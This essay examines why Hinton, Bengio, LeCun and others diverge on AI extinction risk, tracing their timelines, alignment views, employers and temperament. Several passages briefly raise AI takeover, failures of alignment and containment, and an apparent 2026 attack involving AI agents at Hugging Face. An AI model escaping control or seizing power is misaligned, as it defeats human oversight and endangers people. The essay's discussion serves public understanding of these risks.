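The surveys provide even less information about whether researchers think replacement by AI would be a loss. AI Impacts combines extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" in one question. Sutton could give a very high or very low answer, depending on whether he counted succession as disempowerment, and neither answer would show why he disagrees with Hinton.

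## Did the beliefs lead to the positions, or follow from them?

Surveys and comparisons made at one moment can't show whether a researcher's beliefs or their position came first. A researcher might be alarmed because they expect powerful AI soon, or might be alarmed for some other reason and then find short timelines easy to believe. Changes of mind are a better test because they can show which changed first. Hinton and Bengio both changed their minds in 2023, while LeCun, who had worked in the same circle for decades and saw the same systems, did not.

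People often tidy up their reasons afterwards, so what they said at the time is better evidence than what they remember.

### Hinton in 2023

Bostrom told a 2015 conference at the Royal Society in London that some people thought controlling AI was hopeless and others thought the problem would solve itself, so neither group saw any reason to try (The New Yorker, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, 2015). Hinton then told him he was in the hopeless camp. Hinton said he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and that political systems would use it to terrorise people (exchange quoted on the blog New Savanna, 2015). When the New Yorker journalist asked whether people could control such a machine, Hinton answered that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, apart from babies and their mothers. *Geoff Hinton quits Google*, an online discussion from 2023, quotes the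 end of that conversation.

So eight years before his public alarm, Hinton already doubted that people could control superior machines, and he already distrusted governments. He even had the example behind his later proposal for maternal AI. What changed was the date:

| When he spoke | When machines might match or surpass people | In calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | No sooner than 2070 | 2070 or later |
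| March 2023 | 20 years or less | By 2043 |
| May 2023 | 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 |
| 2025 | 10 years or less | By 2035 |
| November 2026 | 3 to 10 years | 2029 to 2036 |

Almost all of the movement had happened by the spring of 2023. His latest range lies entirely within the wider one he gave that May.

Hinton also seems to have shortened his timeline before he became alarmed. *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk* quotes a CBS interview from 25 March 2023, in which he had already cut his forecast for AGI to 20 years or less. Asked whether he shared the fear that AGI could be massively dangerous, he said "I do a bit", and he put the chance of extinction somewhere between 1% and 100%. By early May he was calling the existential risk serious and fairly close. That was only five weeks later, though, and he may have been more guarded in March because he still worked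 for Google.

### The shared-weights argument

GPT-4 impressed Hinton, but he also had a new idea about hardware. He had been studying analog computers, which could run neural networks on very little power by exploiting the physical quirks of each chip. CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) summarises a lecture he gave on the subject in Cambridge in May 2023. A network that relies on one chip's quirks can't move to another chip, whereas many machines can run identical copies of a digital network, although it needs far more power.

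Suppose 10,000 copies start with the same weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection, and each copy studies different data. Each works out the change to the weights, Δ, that would improve its own performance. The copies then average these changes and all apply the result:

New weights = old weights + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₀,₀₀₀) ÷ 10,000

Every copy has now learned from all 10,000 sets of data. People can't do this, because no two brains have the same wiring and one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's head. They have to talk instead, and Bengio puts the speed of spoken language at 39 bits a second. If a network has a trillion weights of 16 bits each, passing them on at that speed would take:

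16 × 10¹² bits ÷ 39 bits per second ≈ 4.1 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 13,000 years

A data link that carries 400 billion bits a second could do it in 40 seconds.

Hinton also thought digital networks stored knowledge more efficiently than brains. He put GPT-4 at about a trillion connections and the brain at 100 trillion, and guessed that GPT-4 held a thousand times as much knowledge as a person. On those figures, it stored 100,000 times as much per connection. He concluded that backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to change a network's weights, may be a better way to learn than whatever the brain does. The comparison is very loose, because much of the brain's wiring is for seeing and moving, which he didn't count as knowledge.

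Copying weights spreads what the copies learn, but it can't create data worth learning from, and the ten-thousandth set of data usually adds less than the first. Digital networks could already be copied before 2023, but GPT-4 added evidence that this advantage mattered. At a panel at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2023, recorded by CBMM (2023), Hinton said that for 50 years he had thought making AI more like the brain would make it work better, and that he no longer really believed this.

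The argument is about machines' ability to learn and doesn't address what goals they will have. It gave Hinton a reason to expect superhuman machines sooner, and that expectation, combined with his older doubts about control, led to his position on existential risk.

### Hinton hears a shorter forecast

In November 2026 a warning from Christiano scared Hinton. According to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026), Hinton said that he had been the one scaring other people by telling them machines might become smarter than humans within 10 years, whereas Christiano was talking about 18 months. Hinton planned to tell the leaders of the 27 European Union countries, whom he was due to brief in Dublin two days later. 24 Chasa reported that Christiano's forecasts had led Hinton to consider a much earlier danger.

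Hinton didn't adopt 18 months as his own forecast. BetaKit quotes Christiano as saying there was "material risk even within the next six to 18 months", which means some chance of a takeover in that time. Hinton's 10 years referred to machines becoming smarter than people, which would probably come before a takeover. A social media post announced that Christiano had convinced Hinton timelines might be as short as 18 months, but Hinton's own words show only that he took the possibility seriously and found it frightening.

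When Hinton changed his view in 2023, he had tried GPT-4 himself and had his own technical argument, but in 2026 he was relying on his colleague Christiano. That can be sensible, because Christiano sits on the committee that has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models, and he may know things that Hinton doesn't. But if Hinton now worries about the next 18 months because Christiano does, their views count as only one piece of evidence for that timeframe.

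### What moved Bengio

In 2018 Bengio said he was not concerned about superintelligent AI improving itself and threatening humanity. AI Impacts records that he thought such scenarios were "not realistic" and incompatible with how people built AI at the time, though he was happy for others to study them.

Bengio later explained his change of mind in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay from August 2023. He writes that he read Russell's *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019 and understood the argument that a machine's goals might differ from people's. The argument didn't change his view that AI research was on a good course, because he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. He and his colleagues also assumed that a machine that far off would work quite differently from current ones, which made safeguards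 hard to design.

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, its mastery of language impressed him more than its mistakes. GPT-4 then reasoned better, probably without any fundamental change in design. Bengio had also spent more than two years on a method that might give neural networks the deliberate reasoning they lacked, so his own research gave him reason to think the remaining gap could close. His forecast fell to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

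By his account, he then signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, partly because he feared that people would misuse such systems. He says he read more about AI safety only after that, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. If he has the order right, he shortened his timeline first, then began to change his position, and later became more convinced of the alignment problem. The shorter timeline gave him a reason to study alignment, and what he read alarmed him further.

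Bengio's standard of proof also changed, which none of the four beliefs covers. In 2018 he dismissed the danger because it didn't look realistic given the science of the time. By May 2023 he was arguing that if experts disagree about whether AI is dangerous, people don't know, and must protect themselves. In his essay, he compares this with two physicists' disagreement about nuclear chain reactions in 1939. Enrico Fermi put the chance of one at about 10% and thought the cautious response was to play it down. Leo Szilard thought it was to prepare for one, and he could have thought so even if he shared Fermi's estimate.

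Bengio says that emotion had held him back. Accepting the danger meant asking whether his life's work was harmful, and he had been "looking the other way". According to TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and needed all winter and much of the spring to begin adjusting. He also writes about his love for his grandson, who was then 20 months old. The child must have been born around the end of 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT was released, so Bengio's love for him may explain why the danger mattered so much to Bengio, but not why he noticed it when he did.

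### Why the same systems left LeCun unmoved

In 2018 LeCun said that the desire to take over the world is correlated with testosterone, not with intelligence. Eight years later he was still not worried about extinction. This could be stubbornness, but the earlier formula also predicts roughly this position for someone who thinks alignment is easy.

Suppose ChatGPT persuaded both A and B, the invented people from the earlier example, to raise their chance of superhuman machines within 20 years from 5% to 80%, with their other estimates unchanged:

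| Person | Chance that alignment and containment both fail | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% | 1% | 16% |
| B | 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.16% |

The risk rises sixteenfold for both A and B, but only A has much reason to warn anyone. Hinton was like A in 2015, because he thought the date was distant and had serious doubts about control. LeCun is like B, and he also resisted the new timeline because he thought language models were the wrong route.

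This helps explain why beliefs about alignment best separate Hinton and Bengio from LeCun, even though a change in timeline set off Hinton's and Bengio's alarm. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told The New Yorker in 2015 that many of the disagreements came down to the time scale people had in mind. He was right about Hinton and Bengio, but not about Sutton, who in the same article gave a 25% chance that AI would arrive by 2030. Sutton expected AI to arrive decades earlier than Hinton did, but he wasn't alarmed.

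| Belief | Hinton, 2015 to 2023 | Bengio, 2018 to 2023 | LeCun, 2018 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines soon | From 2070 or later to 5 to 20 years | From decades or centuries to 5 to 20 years | Still thinks AI needs new methods |
| Alignment hard | Already doubted control | From hopeful to worried | Confident throughout |
| Distrust | Already distrusted governments | Wanted regulation before and after | Openly accused AI companies from 2023 |
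| Replacement a loss | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

The behaviour of real agents can settle what LeCun should think about control, though timelines can't. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face might have changed his mind, but he blamed the test environments. If he would explain every future incident the same way, no incident could count against his view.

### Money and employers

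Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reports that Hinton left Google partly because of his age, though his departure is often described as a sacrifice. He was 75, his memory was worse, and he kept forgetting things when he programmed. According to ABC News, he also kept his investment in Cohere, a company that builds language models. Cohere's head, Aidan Gomez, thought that talk of extinction was harming practical work on policy. Hinton's warnings therefore conflicted with his financial interests, but he didn't give up a career to make them.

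Hinton's departure from Google is better evidence that employers affect what people say. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, was upset that he had not spoken out while he had power there, particularly after the company forced out her colleague Timnit Gebru in 2020. Asked about Gebru, Hinton said it was easier to voice concerns after leaving. Other researchers may be keeping similar concerns to themselves.

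LeCun worked at Meta for 12 years, seven of them as chief AI scientist, according to *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026). While he was there, his views suited a company that published its models and disliked rules against doing so. In October 2023 he wrote that at least one large company, meaning Meta, was releasing open models and "not lying" about existential risk, VentureBeat reported. But he kept the same view after he left, so Meta's salary can't be why he still holds it.

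Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* points out that LeCun now has a different, commercial interest, because he competes with the companies he criticises. He published his design for world models years before he founded AMI Labs, so the belief came before the business, though the business does make the belief harder to give up.

Amodei said in July 2017, when he worked at OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist, that he could see no reason in principle why AGI couldn't destroy humanity, so Anthropic's revenue can't explain where that fear came from. The revenue could more easily explain why he thinks he should build the technology anyway. His worry about a world without AI, which is a reason to build it, also dates from 2017, but he was already paid to build AI then, so his job could have influenced that view.

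Amodei's rivals still treat his warnings as a sales pitch. In a leaked memo, a senior OpenAI executive said Anthropic's message was built on fear and on the idea that a small elite should control AI, according to Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’*. LeCun wrote in June 2025 that anyone who feared AGI and kept working on it must either be "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or have a huge superiority complex, as The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* reported. By October 2026 he was calling Amodei honest but deluded. He had also called the warnings terrible marketing, which fits poorly with the idea that they are meant to sell Claude. They could still help Anthropic by encouraging rules that keep competitors out.

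Employers don't explain the three Turing Award winners' positions very well either. Hinton worked for Google for a decade and Bengio never took a job with a large technology company, yet they reached similar conclusions. Bengio now leads a nonprofit that needs donors, and Gizmodo, as cited by Infobae, noted that some safety organisations raise money and that urgency helps them do it. But Gizmodo thought it would be cynical to treat fundraising as the whole explanation.

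### Temperament

When a reporter asked Bengio in May 2023 how his views differed from Hinton's, he said, "He's kind of a pessimistic person, and I'm more on the optimistic side." Hinton gave a similar account of himself that year, telling MIT Technology Review, "I'm mildly depressed, which is why I'm scared." He said that optimists underestimate the chance of bad events, pessimists overestimate it, and mildly depressed people usually get it right.

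Psychologists call this idea depressive realism, and the evidence for it is weak. Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues failed to reproduce the effect in 2022.

Temperament also can't explain the timing. Hinton was at least as gloomy in 2015, when he thought the machines were more than 50 years away and carried on with his research. Bengio, the optimist, changed his mind within months of Hinton. Temperament may well affect the figures they give, and Hinton's highest is well above Bengio's. It may also have made LeCun more inclined to expect that engineers will cope. But nobody has measured the three men's optimism separately from their opinions about AI.

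### Effective altruism and friendship

LeCun has a social explanation for the alarm. He told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and said he meant effective altruism. This movement tries to use reason and evidence to do the most good, and has become deeply concerned with AI risk. LeCun called it "super toxic" and said its followers in AI companies suffer from paranoia.

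The charge has some basis in Amodei's case. He spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2017, and his brother-in-law, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker aligned with the movement. Amodei denies being an adherent, and Anthropic says its employees hold a range of views. Family and friends could have influenced his fears, but people also join movements because they already share their concerns, and his connections alone don't establish which happened.

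Forlini also mentions a report that some staff at AI companies had sought counselling because they feared their work could do serious harm. LeCun thinks such distress causes bad judgement, but it could equally result from believing, rightly or wrongly, that one's job might help kill everyone.

His explanation works much less well for Hinton and Bengio. Most of their colleagues in deep learning dismissed the danger, and their friend LeCun was the best known of those who did. After Hinton left Google, a commenter on *Geoff Hinton quits Google* urged people in the alignment community to contact him and coordinate their messages, which would have been odd advice if the community had already recruited him. Hinton's Cambridge lecture for a centre that studies existential risk also came several weeks after he went public.

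His ties have grown since. The 2026 lectures that frightened him were part of a series named after him, and Christiano and Wiblin note that he co-founded the foundation behind it. Social ties may therefore help maintain or deepen an alarm they didn't create. But they don't determine opinions. In October 2023, at the height of his public argument with Hinton and Bengio, LeCun posted a picture of the three of them with a reminder that people can disagree about important things and still be good friends.

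### Telling reasons from rationalisations

Each side accuses the other of self-interest. Hinton accused Altman of it, and Ng accused the large technology companies, which he said were lying about some risks. Both accusations could be true of particular people without showing how dangerous AI is. Someone who benefits from a claim may still be right, and others can check the claim against the evidence.

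A person's motive matters more when outsiders have to take their word for something. Suppose a listener puts the chance of serious danger at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and thinks a retired researcher would warn the public with 80% probability if the danger were real and 20% if it weren't. A warning from the researcher multiplies the odds by 80 ÷ 20 = 4, which raises the listener's estimate to about 31%. If a company head would warn with 80% probability if the danger were real and 60% if it weren't, because warnings help the business, a warning multiplies the odds by only 1.33 and raises the estimate to about 13%.

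The same reasoning applies to reassurance from someone whose company would suffer from regulation, but not to an argument that listeners can check, such as the one about sharing weights, which is equally good whoever makes it.

Predictions are one way to tell a reason from a rationalisation. In 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that machines would need at least 20 more years of basic research to describe the content of an image. A month later Google announced a network that could write captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio said the network merely associated objects with words and didn't understand what it saw. He admitted that he was wrong if human intelligence worked the same way, but asked, "How do you decide?" He could have said beforehand what a machine would have to do to show that it understood a picture.

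Christiano's claim of "material risk" within 18 months has a similar weakness, and forecasts about specific experiments would be easier to check. Researchers could also write down what would change their minds. Bengio came close in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*. He said he would really like someone to convince him there was no need to worry, and he set out the arguments so that others could find the flaws.

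A view is also less likely to be a rationalisation if it is difficult or inconvenient for the person who holds it. Hinton gave up a belief about the brain that had guided his research for 50 years. Bengio had to accept that work he was proud of might prove destructive. Both men have also gained influence and attention from their warnings, however. LeCun, as Meta's chief AI scientist, was advising students not to work on language models while the company was spending heavily on them, which is good evidence that he meant what he said about them. His lack of worry about extinction was never as inconvenient for Meta, so it is harder to test in the same way.
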